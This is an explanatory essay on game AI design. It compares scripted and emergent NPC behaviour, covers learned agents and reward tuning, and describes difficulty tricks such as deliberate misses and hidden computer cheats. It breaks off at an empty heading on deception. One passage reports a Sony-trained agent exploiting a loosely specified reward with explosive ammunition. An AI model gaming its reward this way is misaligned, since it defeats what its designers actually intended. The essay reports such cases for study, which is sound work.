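# Designer control versus emergent behavior in game AI, and its lesson for predictable agents

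## How game characters are made and who decides what they do

A non-player character, or NPC, is a video game character that the program controls, such as an enemy, a companion or a bystander. Developers call the code behind it game AI, although its purpose differs from that of most AI research. *What is Game AI?* (Dill, 2013) argues that game AI should give the player a particular experience, such as suspense, fear or a feeling of power, and that the right technique is whichever one produces that experience. Dill contrasts this with Wikipedia's definition of an intelligent agent as a system that perceives its surroundings and acts to maximize its chances of success.

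A designer can decide what a game character will do by writing down its options and triggers in advance, which produces authored behavior. Developers can instead give the character general rules and accept whatever happens when those rules interact, including emergent behavior that nobody specifically wrote. Most games mix the two approaches, and developers have argued for decades about the right mix. People who build autonomous software agents for real work now face a similar choice.

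The running example is a guard in a stealth game, where the player tries to slip past enemies unseen. The guard walks a patrol. If it hears a noise, it goes to look. If it sees the player, it gives chase, and thirty seconds after losing sight of the player it gives up and returns to its patrol. This is a very ordinary game character. Al Enezi (2024), in a doctoral thesis on NPC behavior, lists patrol, search and interception among the tasks of stealth guards. Epic Games' *Behavior Tree in Unreal Engine Quick Start Guide*, a beginner's tutorial for a widely used commercial kit for building games, teaches readers to build nearly the same enemy, except that it can't hear and gives up after four seconds.

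### The update cycle

A game's characters have to keep moving even when the player does nothing, so nearly every game runs a loop. *Game Loop*, a chapter of the handbook Game Programming Patterns, divides it into three parts: reading the player's input, advancing the world by one small step (usually AI first, then physics), and drawing the result. Programmers call one turn of the loop a frame or a tick. At 60 frames a second, each frame has to fit into about 16 milliseconds, and a guard gets only a small part of that time. A guard that chases the player for thirty seconds is updated over 1,800 frames.

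Programmers have to write behavior to fit the game loop. A lecture from Hacettepe University (2024) gives the example of a skeleton that walks back and forth. The working code stores the skeleton's position and direction between frames and moves it one step at a time. The more obvious code, which moves it a hundred steps right and then a hundred steps left, would finish the whole walk before the game could draw any of it. Far more elaborate characters also combine stored information with a procedure that the game runs repeatedly.

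The guard's procedure has to sense, choose and act. Sensing is mostly geometry, such as checking whether anything blocks a straight line between the guard's eyes and the player, or whether a noise occurred close enough to hear. Epic Games provides a separate perception system for this, covering sight, sound and damage. The findings go into a small store of facts called a blackboard, which in the tutorial has only three entries: which character the guard is pursuing, whether it has a clear view of that character, and where it is heading on patrol.

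Once the program has chosen an action, it finds a path across the walkable ground, moves the figure along it and plays a walking or running animation. Epic Games' *Behavior Tree in Unreal Engine Overview* describes the controller, which chooses the action, as separate from the body it takes over, which moves.

The guard moves on every frame but doesn't have to decide what to do that often. Unreal's behavior trees wait for an event, such as the player coming into view, before they switch branches. This saves computation and gives developers a shorter history of decisions to read when something goes wrong. In *Generic Guard AI in Stealth Game with Composite Potential Fields* (Xu and Verbrugge, 2025), the simulated guards made a decision once a second.

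The loop also affects whether a developer can reproduce a bug. A program is deterministic if the same inputs always give the same outputs, so a programmer who finds the inputs that caused a bug can cause it again. Games easily lose this property, for example when each step of the loop covers however much time the last frame took. A fast computer and a slow one then do different numbers of calculations for the same second, their rounding errors differ, and the same bullet ends up in two different places. Game Programming Patterns therefore recommends fixed-size steps for AI and physics, while drawing happens whenever the machine can manage it.

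### Ways of choosing an action

Four methods of choosing a character's actions are common. In a state machine, the character is always in exactly one of a few named states, and written rules determine when it switches to another. A behavior tree arranges the character's options as branches in order of priority, and the program takes the first branch whose conditions hold. For example, the character chases the player if the player is in view and otherwise patrols. Utility scoring rates how worthwhile each available action is at the moment and usually picks the one with the highest score. A planner starts with a goal and a list of actions, each with its requirements and effects, and searches for a sequence that reaches the goal, such as fetching a key to open a door.

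The guard fits a state machine well. Studios don't publish the logic of their guards, so Xu and Verbrugge built a simplified version of a typical commercial guard, with four states: Patrol, Investigate, Chase and Return. In their settings, the guard has three seconds to investigate, at most ten to chase and at most five to return.

The boundaries between the methods are loose. Epic Games' *Overview of State Tree in Unreal Engine* describes a hybrid that selects a state much as a behavior tree selects a branch, but selects again only when a transition requires it. Dill thinks the algorithms are simple and the complexity comes from what developers build on top of them. State machines in particular become hard to manage as they grow, because four states allow at most twelve transitions between them, while ten allow up to ninety.

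### The people and the release date

The designer decides what the player should experience, and therefore how the guard ought to behave. Dill notes that the designer may not be a programmer, and tends to describe the aim in words like "excitement" that nobody can turn directly into a formula. The programmer builds the system that produces the behavior, along with the controls for adjusting it. In Epic's tutorial, for example, a chasing enemy's speed starts out as the number 500 inside a piece of logic, and one further step turns it into an editable field that a designer can change without opening the logic. Such controls give the designer what Dill calls authorial control, the power to tune a character until it produces the intended experience. Mount and Eastman, in their university lecture notes *Artificial Intelligence for Games*, say the system should let a designer specify the nuances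 that make a character interesting and should also be easy to use, though these goals conflict.

In a large studio, more people have a say. Wawro (2016), in *Understanding the AI design behind Ubisoft's biggest games*, interviewed Gabriel Robert and Julien Varnier, who had led AI teams on *Assassin's Creed IV: Black Flag* and *Far Cry 4*. Both favored letting only AI programmers touch the AI code. Yet Varnier considered the job close to design, and Robert thought junior programmers often go wrong by looking for the optimal solution when the character is there to entertain. Money also limits what the programmers can add. Code that makes an enemy jump over cover is cheap, but animators then have to produce the jump, some variations on it and a version for each type of weapon. If the enemy is to remark on what it sees, someone has to record the line, edit it and have it translated into five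 or six languages. Varnier said his teams sometimes dropped an ability solely because of these added costs.

Testers repeatedly play unfinished versions of the game and report problems, such as a guard that gets stuck against a wall or ignores the person shooting at it. The player comes last and can judge the characters only by sight and sound.

Designers have to test a guard's behavior to get it right. Dill describes the work as a cycle of testing the AI, finding the worst problems, correcting them, and testing again. Blendo Games revised eyesight alone several times for *Skin Deep* (2025), a stealth game about sneaking around spaceships full of pirates who are meant to be dim but dangerous. The team first gave each pirate a cone of vision, which was hard to tune because any change to its angle altered both the narrow end near the pirate and the wide end far away. A rectangle worked better,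 tapered near the pirate so that players could creep up on it. But the team had attached the rectangle to the pirate's head, so a pirate glancing up or down could miss a player standing directly in front of it. The team fixed this by adding a half-circle of vision that always faces forward.

*Thief: The Dark Project* (1998) became a classic of the stealth genre, but its stealth system still did not work properly a year and a half into development. That account comes from Game Developer, which drew on an interview with Paul Neurath, the studio's founder. Neurath said part of the solution was to show players clearly how visible they were.

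The cycle has to end by the game's release date. Dill describes schedules as tight, with little margin for error and few chances of an extension if the AI isn't working by then. If a guard character still isn't working in the last week, the team can repair it, simplify it or cut it.

### Three versions of the same guard

Designers can script more or less of the guard's behavior (patrol, investigate, chase, give up). At one extreme, the guard follows a list. *Analyzing Stealth Games with Distractions* (Borodovski and Verbrugge, 2016) models such a guard as a chain of waypoints. Each waypoint holds a place, something to do there (wait, move or turn), a pointer to the next waypoint, and a pointer for each distraction in the level. If the player steps on the broken glass by the gate, the guard stops, turns and takes the route that the pointer for the glass leads to.

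Borodovski and Verbrugge wanted a program that could solve stealth levels, so they needed a guard whose position depends only on the time and on which distractions the player has set off, and when. This also lets a designer tell exactly where the guard will be at the fortieth second. But the guard doesn't react to a noise unless the script links that noise to a response. Their model also leaves out chases, which are awkward to script because the player may run anywhere. A designer who insisted on scripting one might send the guard to the gate, hold it there for thirty seconds and march it back. Xu and Verbrugge report that developers usually still script patrols by hand, and that this is expensive.

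A rule-driven guard responds to kinds of events. In *Skin Deep*, anything that makes a noise or a smell can create what Blendo Games calls an interest point, and pirates who notice the point react to it. A text file defines each kind of interest point with a few numbers. A flushing toilet has priority 0 on a scale that runs to 10, and pirates notice it within 512 of the game's units of distance. Gunshots have a higher priority than falling teapots. If several pirates notice the same point, the closest one investigates and the others keep watch. Designers don't have to write the toilet into any particular pirate's route. The rules also combine. A player who has been in the trash chute gives off a new smell every second, and each smell lasts eight seconds. The pirates end up following the trail, even though the game has no rule about trails.

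A small edit to a rule can have a large effect on a character's behavior. In the 2004 shooter *Half-Life 2*, an idle character that hears something without seeing the source briefly turns toward the sound, then goes back to what it was doing. Valve Developer Community's *AI Perception Behavior Enhancement* shows how to make these characters walk over and investigate by replacing a few lines in one function.

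Xu and Verbrugge's own guard does without named states. The program scores every nearby spot with a weighted sum,

P = w₁ × I + w₂ × C + w₃ × N,

and the guard heads for the spot with the lowest score, after some averaging over the spot's surroundings. I is strongly negative near the last sighting of the player, so it attracts. C is high where guards have recently been, so it repels. N is high in dead ends and narrow corridors. When a guard sees the player, the weight on I jumps to 0.9, and it then drains by 0.05 a second until it reaches 0.4, which takes ten seconds. A designer who wanted thirty could slow the drain to a third, but only as an approximation, because the record of the sighting fades as well and the guard has no single moment of giving up. On grid maps these guards caught a simulated player in 80 percent of trials, against 12 percent for the state machine. Xu and Verbrugge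 have not yet tried them on human players.

The third version has needs of its own and is modeled on *The Sims*, a game about running a household. DLC Lab's *In Brief The Sims* (2018) describes the needs of its characters, called Sims, as attributes that fall continuously, including hunger, tiredness and social contact. The information about how to meet these needs is stored in the objects around the Sims, not in the Sims themselves. In a video transcribed on Amara, for example, a bed offers 10 points of energy and a toilet offers 20 points of bladder relief. Grand Text Auto (2008) mentions a stove worth 5 points against hunger. The developers call these offers advertisements. A Sim without orders lists the offers within the house, weighs them and acts on the result.

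Suppose the guard works this way, with a sense of duty added to its needs. Noises and fleeing intruders advertise duty, and the guardroom stove advertises food. Say (the numbers are invented) that the chase has a pull of 60 when the intruder drops out of sight and loses one point a second, while the stove has a pull of 30. The guard gives up the chase after thirty seconds. If it has missed a meal and the stove's pull is 45, it gives up after fifteen. The designer set neither time limit directly, and has to adjust the guard's appetite or the stove to get the thirty seconds back.

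Dill thinks a character can respond to its circumstances and still remain under authorial control, but that this control takes more thought, because the developer has to work out how a change will affect the character's choices instead of changing the action directly, as in a script. He finds excellent games of both kinds, with *The Sims* more reactive and the online game *World of Warcraft* deliberately more scripted. Players of *The Sims* also have some of this control, since they can set the Sims' free will anywhere from none, where the Sims do only what the player commands, to high, where they go about their days unprompted.

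Commercial developers have long said that a game character should be predictable, easy to tune and easy to debug. They also believe that seeming alive matters more than playing well.

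## The argument for authored characters

Developers who ask for predictable characters can mean several things, depending partly on who is predicting. The designer of a guard in a stealth game knows that it gives up a chase after thirty seconds, but a new player has to learn this by hiding a few times. Some characters stay predictable only to their designers. According to *Notes from Matt Brown's (EA/Maxis) invited talk at AIIDE 2006*, Brown, discussing *The Sims 2*, said players usually mistake complicated hidden computation for random behavior. Players can also notice patterns the designer missed, such as the guard never checking the roof.

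The meaning of "predictable" also depends on whether someone is predicting a single reaction (the guard walks toward a noise), a whole chase or fight, or the outcome. A designer may know exactly how each of five guards responds to a broken window, have little idea how a chase involving all five will go, and still be confident after enough testing that most players will escape.

Determinism is separate from predictability. If a guard chooses which way to search from the exact position of the player's left foot when it loses sight of them, its choice is deterministic, but no player could foresee it. Players can easily predict when a guard will give up, though, even if it does so at a random moment between the 29th and 31st second.

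Even a game's random numbers usually come from a formula that produces the same sequence whenever it starts from the same number, called the seed. The shooter *Halo 3* relies on this for its replays. Max Dyckhoff, an engineer at the game's studio, Bungie, confirmed in the interview *Saved Films/AI Behavior* that a replay works from the seed and the player's recorded inputs. The game runs again from these and reproduces every enemy, projectile and sound. The first time through, though, the player couldn't have known which of two equally good options an enemy would pick.

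Dyckhoff said that few choices in *Halo 3* used random numbers, because "Random AI isn't typically very fun." The exceptions had limits. When a leader dies, some of the small aliens called Grunts may turn into suicide attackers, but Dyckhoff recalled a cap of one at a time on normal difficulty and three on the hardest. The designer could therefore predict the maximum number of Grunts charging at once, though not which ones.

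### Predictable reactions in unpredictable fights

Bungie had worked out much of this for the first *Halo*. In *The Illusion of Intelligence*, their talk at the 2002 Game Developers Conference, Butcher and Griesemer said the game's enemies should be intelligible, interactive and unpredictable. In their slides, they also called for "predictable reactions" and listed randomness as an idea they had discarded. They wanted the unpredictability to come from the player and the situation, with reactions varying in position and timing.

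Elites, the tougher aliens, seek cover when hurt, and a player can learn to count on that. To choose where an Elite goes, the program compares possible standing points on line of sight, distance to the target, nearby cover, friends, enemies and grenades. The same reaction therefore looks different in every fight.

According to Sturtevant's university lecture *History of Game AI*, Bungie reasoned that players enjoy beating predictable enemies, that random enemies are too unpredictable, and that it is better to let the human supply the randomness. The game's physics also supplies some, and Bungie wanted the surprises it produced. In Prima Games' *An interview with Damian Isla of Bungie*, Isla, the AI programmer on *Halo 2*, described chain reactions in which a grenade happens to go off just as a shield fails and a crate flies into somebody else. Butcher and Griesemer ended by recommending flexible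 systems and emergent behavior, with the warning to keep it all "fun and comprehensible".

Other developers have been less welcoming of emergent behavior. GDC Vault's *Turing Tantrums* (2013) lists Ben Sunshine-Hill, then at the game software company Havok, as a speaker in a session of short rants by AI developers. According to the summary of his talk in Game Developer's *Why you shouldn't rely on emergent behavior in your game AI* (2015), he argued that developers who prioritize emergent behavior aren't doing their job. He called emergence a crutch and said developers should know exactly why their AI does what it does. In his view, players should at best find the AI believable, not surprising. This is an experienced developer's opinion, and the summary mentions no supporting data.

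### The five premises

The reasoning behind such views is easier to assess in steps, most of which appear in Dill's chapter:

1. The aim of a game character is to give the player an experience, not to win.
2. Nobody can write that aim down as a score for a program to maximize.
3. Developers therefore have to reach it by repeated trial and adjustment.
4. Adjustment works only if changes have foreseeable effects and developers can explain what a character did.
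5. Strongly emergent or learned behavior offers neither.

If all five premises hold, developers should write their characters' behavior themselves. Choosing an experience as the aim is a value judgment, although claims about what players enjoy can be tested. The other four premises are empirical, at least if the second is about what people manage in practice. The claim about emergent and learned behavior is the most likely to go out of date because it depends on current tools.

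### The aim, and why it resists a formula

Dill compares game characters to cartoon characters such as Wile E. Coyote, who is convincing even though he often does the opposite of maximizing his chances. Skarupke, a former game AI programmer, gives an example from the strategy game *StarCraft II* in the 2020 essay *Why Video Game AI does not Use Machine Learning*. In most of its single-player levels, the player faces a huge enemy force and slowly defeats it. If a strong AI commanded that force, the player would lose quickly.

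Even people who want more machine learning in games accept that a character's skill should serve the player's experience. Sestini, Bergdahl and colleagues (2026) at the publisher Electronic Arts (EA) write in *Augmenting Game AI with Deep Reinforcement Learning* that games don't need superhuman characters, which can frustrate players. But playing well can be part of the experience. An earlier EA project trained a goalkeeper for the football game *EA SPORTS FC 25* with reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error to maximize a numerical reward. Sestini, Bergdahl and colleagues (2025), in *Human-Like Goalkeeping in a Realistic Football Simulation*, had an experienced player face the old and new goalkeepers in short games without knowing which was which. The new one saved 54 percent of shots, compared with 48 percent for the old one, and the tester enjoyed playing against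 it more, partly because scoring had become more rewarding. That is one tester's opinion, but it suggests that the extra saves mattered because they improved the game.

The second premise rests on the vague words designers use for their aims, such as Dill's examples "fun" and "cool attitude". Skarupke gives an example similar to the guard's thirty-second rule. In most games, enemies leave a player alone once the player has run away for long enough. Skarupke says no learning algorithm would ever pick this up, because giving up the search after thirty seconds makes sense only as a rule of the game.

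But a programmer can express the rule as a reward. Suppose (the numbers are invented) that a catch is worth 100 points, that a chasing guard has a 2 percent chance of a catch each second, and that it has nothing else to gain. Each second of chasing is then worth 2 points on average. A penalty of 1 point for each second after the thirtieth changes nothing, but a penalty of 3 points makes it best to give up at thirty seconds. If the programmer applies the 3-point penalty from the first second, the best policy is never to chase. If a level designer narrows the corridors so that the chance of a catch rises to 4 percent, even the 3-point penalty that starts after thirty seconds stops working, and the best policy is to chase until the guard catches the player.

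Skarupke expects more trouble with training than with a state machine, because the guard may not have learned anything else to do, or other rewards may outweigh the penalty. In a state machine, the programmer can count the seconds in the chase state and cancel the chase after thirty. Either way, someone has to choose the thirty-second limit. The designer wants a chase that feels dangerous but escapable, and has no formula for that.

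An exact formula can also reward the wrong thing. In *Coachable Agents for Interactive Gameplay* (2026), Capobianco, van Seijen and colleagues trained an agent at Sony to play the heroine of *Horizon Forbidden West*, who fights animal-like machines. One set of rewards encouraged the agent to remove parts from the machines, and counted both detached and destroyed parts. The agent learned to use explosive ammunition that often took off several parts at once, a tactic the researchers call crude.

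The best reply to the second premise is that a program can learn the score from people's judgments. In *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences* (2017), Christiano and colleagues had people compare examples of an agent's behavior, used a program to fit a reward function to their choices, and trained the agent on that function. Between fifteen minutes and five hours of feedback from a non-expert was enough for most of the tasks they tried. They also taught a simulated car to drive with the flow of traffic.

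Jelley, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Aligning Agents like Large Language Models*, applied the idea to *Bleeding Edge*, a team combat game. Their agent first learned to imitate people from 9,875 hours of recorded play. It then ran to any of three launch pads, as human players do, and the researchers wanted it to pick one particular pad every time. They fitted a reward r to pairs of attempts, using the standard assumption that

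P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B))).

If two attempts have equal rewards, each is equally likely to be preferred, while a lead of 2 points gives the higher-scoring attempt about an 88 percent chance. With around 100 comparisons, the fitted reward predicted more than 90 percent of preferences correctly, and the researchers estimate that a person could supply that many in under an hour. After training on this reward, the agent consistently reached the chosen pad. However, a program, not a person, generated the comparisons from a simple rule (right pad first, then any other pad, then none, with faster attempts ahead of slower ones), so the aim could already be written as a formula. The experiment shows that the method can recover a preference from few examples, but it is still unknown whether it can recover one such as "dangerous but escapable".

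The second premise is therefore safer in a weaker form: nobody can write the score before seeing the character in action. This weaker premise still supports the rest of the argument, because people who rate a character's behavior to improve it are already using trial and adjustment.

### Trial and adjustment

Dill thinks it is far too difficult to get a character right on the first try. Hecker, in *My AIIDE 2010 Lecture on Game AI*, goes further and says that AI behavior and its tuning are game design. If so, developers partly find out what they want as they tune. Bungie's goals changed in this way during the project, and *The Illusion of Intelligence* opens with a plan to explain how.

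People may not have to do the adjusting by hand. *Self-correcting Reward Shaping via Language Models for Reinforcement Learning Agents in Games* (2025) proposes a loop in which a language model repeatedly adjusts the weights of a reward function until the trained agent behaves as the designer specified. Developers may also need fewer rounds of adjustment if they can demonstrate the behavior they want. In *Demonstration of MANA* (2026), Tahmasbi, Singh and Raza let a developer control a character in *Minecraft* and act out its part through movement and dialogue. From roughly two minutes of play, their system produced an aggressive character and a cowardly one, and both behaved consistently in new situations. Two characters with such broad temperaments are an easy case, and a developer who dislikes the result still has to revise it.

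The fourth premise concerns revision. Skarupke describes a combat designer who wants the AI to stop doing something it has done. The programmer has to find out why it happened and change that logic. Dill warns that any change to the code may fix one problem and cause a subtler one elsewhere. He prefers simple algorithms because a developer can keep more of the AI in mind and foresee more of the side effects. In *GDC 2005 Proceeding*, a paper on *Halo 2*, Isla (2005) writes that developers have lost control of a system when they can no longer follow what it is doing.

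The same paper shows that authored characters can become hard to manage too. Three adjustable numbers for each of about 115 behaviors, across about 30 types of character, come to 10,350 numbers. Isla says it is very difficult to tell which of them makes an enemy "feel wrong". To fix this, Bungie let each type of character inherit its numbers from a parent, so designers had to list only the differences. A white Elite, for example, is a tougher and more aggressive red Elite, so it needs new numbers only for those traits. EA had similar trouble with its hand-written goalkeeper, whose rules for where to stand had grown into a state machine inside a state of another state machine. Sestini and colleagues describe it as hard to expand and maintain.

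Developers also need less foresight if they can check results quickly. EA checked the learned goalkeeper with 344 automatic tests, each of which set up a situation and checked whether the goalkeeper did what the designers expected. When testers found a new failure, the team added a test for it. A team that can run all these tests after every change doesn't have to predict each side effect, although it can only catch the ones it has tests for. I'd therefore weaken the fourth premise so that it requires either foreseeable effects or fast and thorough checks for adjustment. Explanations make both easier.

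### Emergent and learned behavior

The last premise combines two different things. When hand-written rules interact in unplanned ways, a developer can still read them and trace what happened. Bungie wrote a rule for *Halo 3* that made certain enemies huddle when their leader died. Human marines turned out to huddle too, because one of them happened to hold a higher rank. According to Dyckhoff, the team noticed this and kept it because it was cool. Emergence becomes harder to manage as the rules multiply. In *Emergent Behaviour*, written the same year as Sunshine-Hill's talk, Stolk (2013) agreed that a modern AI system can easily outgrow its developer's understanding, but said he was still a big fan of planners.

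A trained network has no such rules to read. EA's goalkeeper provides unusually good evidence on what happens when developers try to correct one. Experts picked out three situations that it handled badly, and the team retrained it on them one after another, mixing old and new experience half and half. Sestini and colleagues measured how often it succeeded after each step:

| Situation | Before | After fix 1 | After fix 2 | After fix 3 |
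|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regular training situations | 90.0% | 88.0% | 88.4% | 88.6% |
| Problem 1 | 28.4% | 77.6% | 70.4% | 69.0% |
| Problem 2 | 13.8% | 0.1% | 60.4% | 49.2% |
| Problem 3 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.1% | 14.0% |

The first correction worked in the situation it targeted but almost eliminated the goalkeeper's modest ability in the second. Defenders of authored behavior worry about this kind of side effect. Each later fix also slightly worsened the goalkeeper's performance on the problems already fixed.

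However, the average over all four rows rose from 33 to 55 percent, and each fix took three to six hours. The learned goalkeeper passed 91.5 percent of the expert tests. The hand-written goalkeeper, for which the studio had originally built the tests, passed 94 percent. EA adopted the method for the next release in the series, so a large studio found learned behavior adjustable enough to sell, at least for one well-defined job.

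Sony's agent is adjustable in another way. Capobianco and colleagues trained it on the reward

r = r_task + θ₁r₁ + θ₂r₂ + … + θₙrₙ,

where r_task is the reward for winning, each numbered r rewards one style of fighting, and the weights θ set how much each style counts. The network also receives the weights as input, so a user can change them during play without retraining. In *Horizon Forbidden West* the agent learned 18 styles and switched between weapons in 3.5 steps on average, at five steps a second. Turning up the weight on close combat made it fight that way more consistently, but its win rate could fall from nearly 100 percent to 40. A designer could plot that trade-off and choose a point on it, which is tunability in a fairly strong sense. It covers only the styles that somebody thought of before training. A designer who wants a nineteenth has to train again.

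Researchers have made less progress in explaining what learned characters do. Sestini and colleagues (2026) still call these characters black boxes that are hard to interpret and assess. *Combining Reinforcement Learning and Behavior Trees for NPCs in Video Games* (2025) cites a study that found behavior-tree characters still more viable than learned ones, and adds that learned characters complicate testing. The fifth premise now looks too strong about adjusting learned characters but roughly right about explaining them.

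Dill's own position is more moderate than the five premises. He draws a rough graph of common architectures to show a trade-off between authorial control and reactivity, the ability to respond to the details of the moment. He leaves behavior trees off the graph because their place depends on what developers put inside them. But he considers control and reactivity compatible. For example, with the hungry guard that abandoned its chase after fifteen seconds, the designer could let hunger affect the decision and add a rule that every chase lasts between twenty-five and thirty-five seconds.

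EA's researchers recommend a similar compromise, adding learned behavior to hand-written systems instead of replacing those systems. The goalkeeper's network controls only where the goalkeeper stands, and a state machine still triggers the switch to making a save. In an experiment with the shooter *Battlefield 6*, a network controlled a soldier's movement inside an ordinary behavior tree, while hand-written code handled aiming and shooting. The soldier won 11 of 20 duels against a fully hand-coded opponent, so it fought about as well, and the researchers judged that it moved more like a person.

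## Opponents designed to be beaten

If game characters exist to give players an experience, developers usually want an enemy to lose, but only after a fight the player enjoys. A perfect opponent rarely provides that kind of fight. *Cleverness isn’t everything for a gaming artificial intelligence* (Heaven, 2016) reports that the European Go champion Fan Hui lost five straight games to Google DeepMind's AlphaGo program and said it was like playing against a wall.

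Weak opponents disappoint players too. Unlike a weak opponent, one tuned for enjoyment could often play better, but its developers have chosen when and how it falls short, so that the player has a hard fight and a good chance of winning. *Intelligent Mistakes* (West, 2009) illustrates the difference with chess. The simplest way to weaken a chess program is to let it calculate less, but it then makes blunders no human would make, and the player no longer seems to face a real opponent. The programmers of Fritz instead made it look for moves that give the player a chance to win a piece or a better position. Once the player has the advantage, Fritz plays to win. This approach takes a lot of computation.

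Players also judge an opponent by what they think it intended. In West's first commercial game, *Steve Davis World Snooker*, the computer aimed for the most valuable ball it could pot, with a random error on the easy setting. The client complained that the easy setting's positional play was too good, meaning that it seemed skilled at leaving the cue ball in a good spot for the next shot. The program never calculated where the cue ball would stop, but it could pot a ball from almost anywhere, so every stopping place looked well chosen. West now recommends calculating more, so that the computer misses on purpose and leaves the cue ball where the player has a good shot.

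### Missing, waiting and taking turns

In a shooter, the program has the player's exact position and could hit with every shot. Lars Lidén's 2004 book chapter *Artificial Stupidity* suggests ways to hold it back, and *Artificial Intelligence and Computer Games*, a university lecture by Laird and Jamin, lists eleven of them. An enemy that has just spotted the player should run for cover or find a good firing position before it shoots. Its first shot should miss, which startles the player and gives them a second to respond. Enemies should also warn the player before attacking. If many of them can attack, only a couple should do so at a time, while the others reload or change places to look busy.

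*AI in First-Person Shooter Games*, a set of slides based partly on Lidén's material, describes how to produce a deliberate miss. The program calculates the chance of a hit from the enemy's skill, the distance, the player's speed and how much of the player is behind cover. If a random number is above that chance, the enemy fires at a point outside the player's body but within view, so that the player sees the near miss.

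Suppose five enemies each fire 4 shots a second, a hit does 10 damage, and the player has 100 health. If n enemies fire with accuracy a, the player survives for an average of

T = 100 / (n × 4 × 10 × a) seconds.

| Enemies firing | Accuracy | Damage per second | Average survival |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 100% | 200 | 0.5 seconds |
| 2 | 100% | 80 | 1.25 seconds |
| 5 | 30% | 60 | 1.7 seconds |
| 2 | 30% | 24 | 4.2 seconds |

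If all five enemies fired with 12 percent accuracy, the player would still last 4.2 seconds, but nearly nine in ten of their 20 shots a second would miss. Hale (2009), in *7 Ways to Make Your AI Smarter*, warns that very inaccurate enemies look stupid, because players find they can stand in the open and pick them off. The attack limit lets developers keep each enemy reasonably accurate.

Hale also dislikes scattering shots in a cone around the player, and thinks it looks better if a whole burst misses. Having each burst hit or miss as a whole makes the fight more erratic. If the two attackers each fire one four-shot burst a second, and 30 percent of the bursts hit with every shot and the rest miss, the player still lasts about five seconds on average. But the chance of dying within two seconds rises from less than 1 percent to about 8 percent, so the designer may have to reduce the damage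 from each shot.

### Mistakes and timely help

Lidén also suggests that enemies should occasionally fumble while reloading or step on a mine they know how to avoid. Since players will look for weaknesses anyway, he prefers to give them deliberate ones, such as slow reactions to attacks from behind. Developers can also cover for mistakes they didn't plan. If an enemy's grenade bounces back to its feet, the enemy should notice and shout "Doh!" so that the bounce doesn't look like a programming error.

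In a poker game that West worked on, weak and strong computer players made the same calculations by simulating tens of thousands of hands. The strong ones then made the best play, while the weak ones sometimes called a bet when their chances didn't justify it. In an invented example, the player bets 100 into a pot of 50, and the computer has a 25 percent chance of winning. If it calls, it pays 100 for a one-in-four chance at 250, and loses 37.50 on average. Plenty of people would make that call, so the player can't tell from one hand that the mistake was deliberate.

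Another of Lidén's tricks is for enemies to attack hard until the player is nearly dead and then ease off. Hunicke and Chapman, in *AI for Dynamic Difficulty Adjustment in Games*, designed a more systematic version called Hamlet for the shooter *Half-Life*. It treats the total damage a player will take as normally distributed, and estimates the probability of running out of health as

P = 1 − F(z),

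where z is the player's current health and F(z) is the probability of taking that much damage or less. A player with 45 health who faces the two attackers from the table for another two seconds can expect 48 damage, with a standard deviation of about 18. P is then about 57 percent. Hamlet could respond by making the attackers less accurate or placing a health pack nearby. Hunicke and Chapman thought that changes to enemies already in view might make their behavior hard to interpret, while changes to enemies still waiting offstage would be harder to notice but less certain to work. They had not yet tested Hamlet on a broad sample of players.

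Racing games often use rubber-banding, in which computer-driven cars speed up when they fall behind the player and slow down when they get ahead. Suppose a car normally matches the player's speed, and speeds up by 0.02 meters a second for every meter it is behind. A 100-meter lead shrinks to 50 meters in about 35 seconds. If the player drives 1 meter a second faster than the car's normal speed, the lead settles at 50 meters, whether the race lasts five minutes or an hour.

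Soren Johnson, who designed *Civilization IV*, wrote in Game Developer's *GD Column 7* (2009) that players often notice rubber-banding, and then enjoy winning less and become suspicious when they lose. He found that they accept it more readily when it is an open rule of the game. In *Mario Kart*, drivers at the back get better items than the leader, and players know they will get the same help if they fall behind.

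### Hidden help in strategy games

In the original *Warcraft* (1994), the player built a base, gathered resources and recruited an army. The computer opponent appeared to do the same, but according to Dill, who checked the story with Blizzard's AI lead Bob Fitch, it waited for a fixed time and then created units from nothing, just beyond the player's sight. It kept sending them until the player's defenses were close to collapse, and then stopped. As a result, good and bad players alike narrowly won an epic battle.

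Dill's own team used two subtler cheats in *Kohan 2*. About every 30 seconds, the computer had a random chance of exploring a place chosen because it contained something worth finding. The program also tracked roughly how strong the enemy was in each area, though not where individual units were. Dill defends this kind of help by pointing out that people accept their own bad guesses as part of the game but think the computer is stupid when it guesses badly. Reviewers noticed neither cheat, and much of the intelligent behavior they praised was a side effect of the cheating.

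Johnson's talk "Playing to Lose" covered the AI of the *Civilization* games, in which players build rival empires. In a preview of the talk, Johnson (2008) contrasted "good" AI, which is the player's opponent, with "fun" AI, which is an extension of the game's design. In Designer Notes' *Playing to Lose*, he later placed *Civilization* somewhere between these extremes. He also hoped to prove that the series could never have a "fair" difficulty level, in which the computer plays the same game as the human.

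His column lists the cheats that players accepted and the ones they hated. Players rarely minded that the computer paid less for units, buildings and technology at higher difficulty levels. But they were angry when it received a Wonder, a unique and expensive building, for free after they had spent many turns on the same one. Players accepted it when the computer finished the Wonder first because of steady discounts.

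Players also complained when the computer played fairly. In *Civilization III*, the developers made the computer's empires treat human and computer rivals alike in diplomacy. Like skilled players, these empires sold technology to poor neighbors for whatever they could pay. This trade kept them all at about the same level, and players concluded that they were ganging up on the human. For the next game, the developers deliberately weakened the computer empires' ability to trade with each other.

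### Altered odds

The tactics game *XCOM 2* shows the player a soldier's chance of hitting before each shot. In *Jake Solomon explains the careful use of randomness in XCOM 2*, the lead designer said that players see 85 percent and feel that the shot basically shouldn't miss, so at the lower difficulty settings the true chance is often closer to 95 percent. At 95 percent, two shots in a row would both miss about once in 400 tries, compared with once in 44 at 85 percent. *XCOM 2 Is (Un)Fair*, a player's analysis on Giant Bomb, describes extra help after misses on the Commander setting, where a 50 percent shot rises to 65 percent after one miss and 80 percent after two. This lowers the probability of three misses in a row from 12.5 percent to 3.5 percent.

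*Dispatch*, a comedy about assigning superheroes to jobs, borrowed the idea. PC Gamer's *Just like XCOM, superhero comedy Dispatch cheats random percentages of success* quotes its directors explaining how. Any job with a displayed chance above 76 percent automatically succeeded. After this had helped the player three times, the game used the true odds until such a job failed, and then the help returned. If every automatic success counted toward the three, jobs shown at 80 percent would succeed 87.5 percent of the time on average, with at least three successes between failures. Testers told the developers that the game felt fair, if a bit easy at times. The developers switched the help off for the chaotic final episode.

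### Cheating, suspicion and deception

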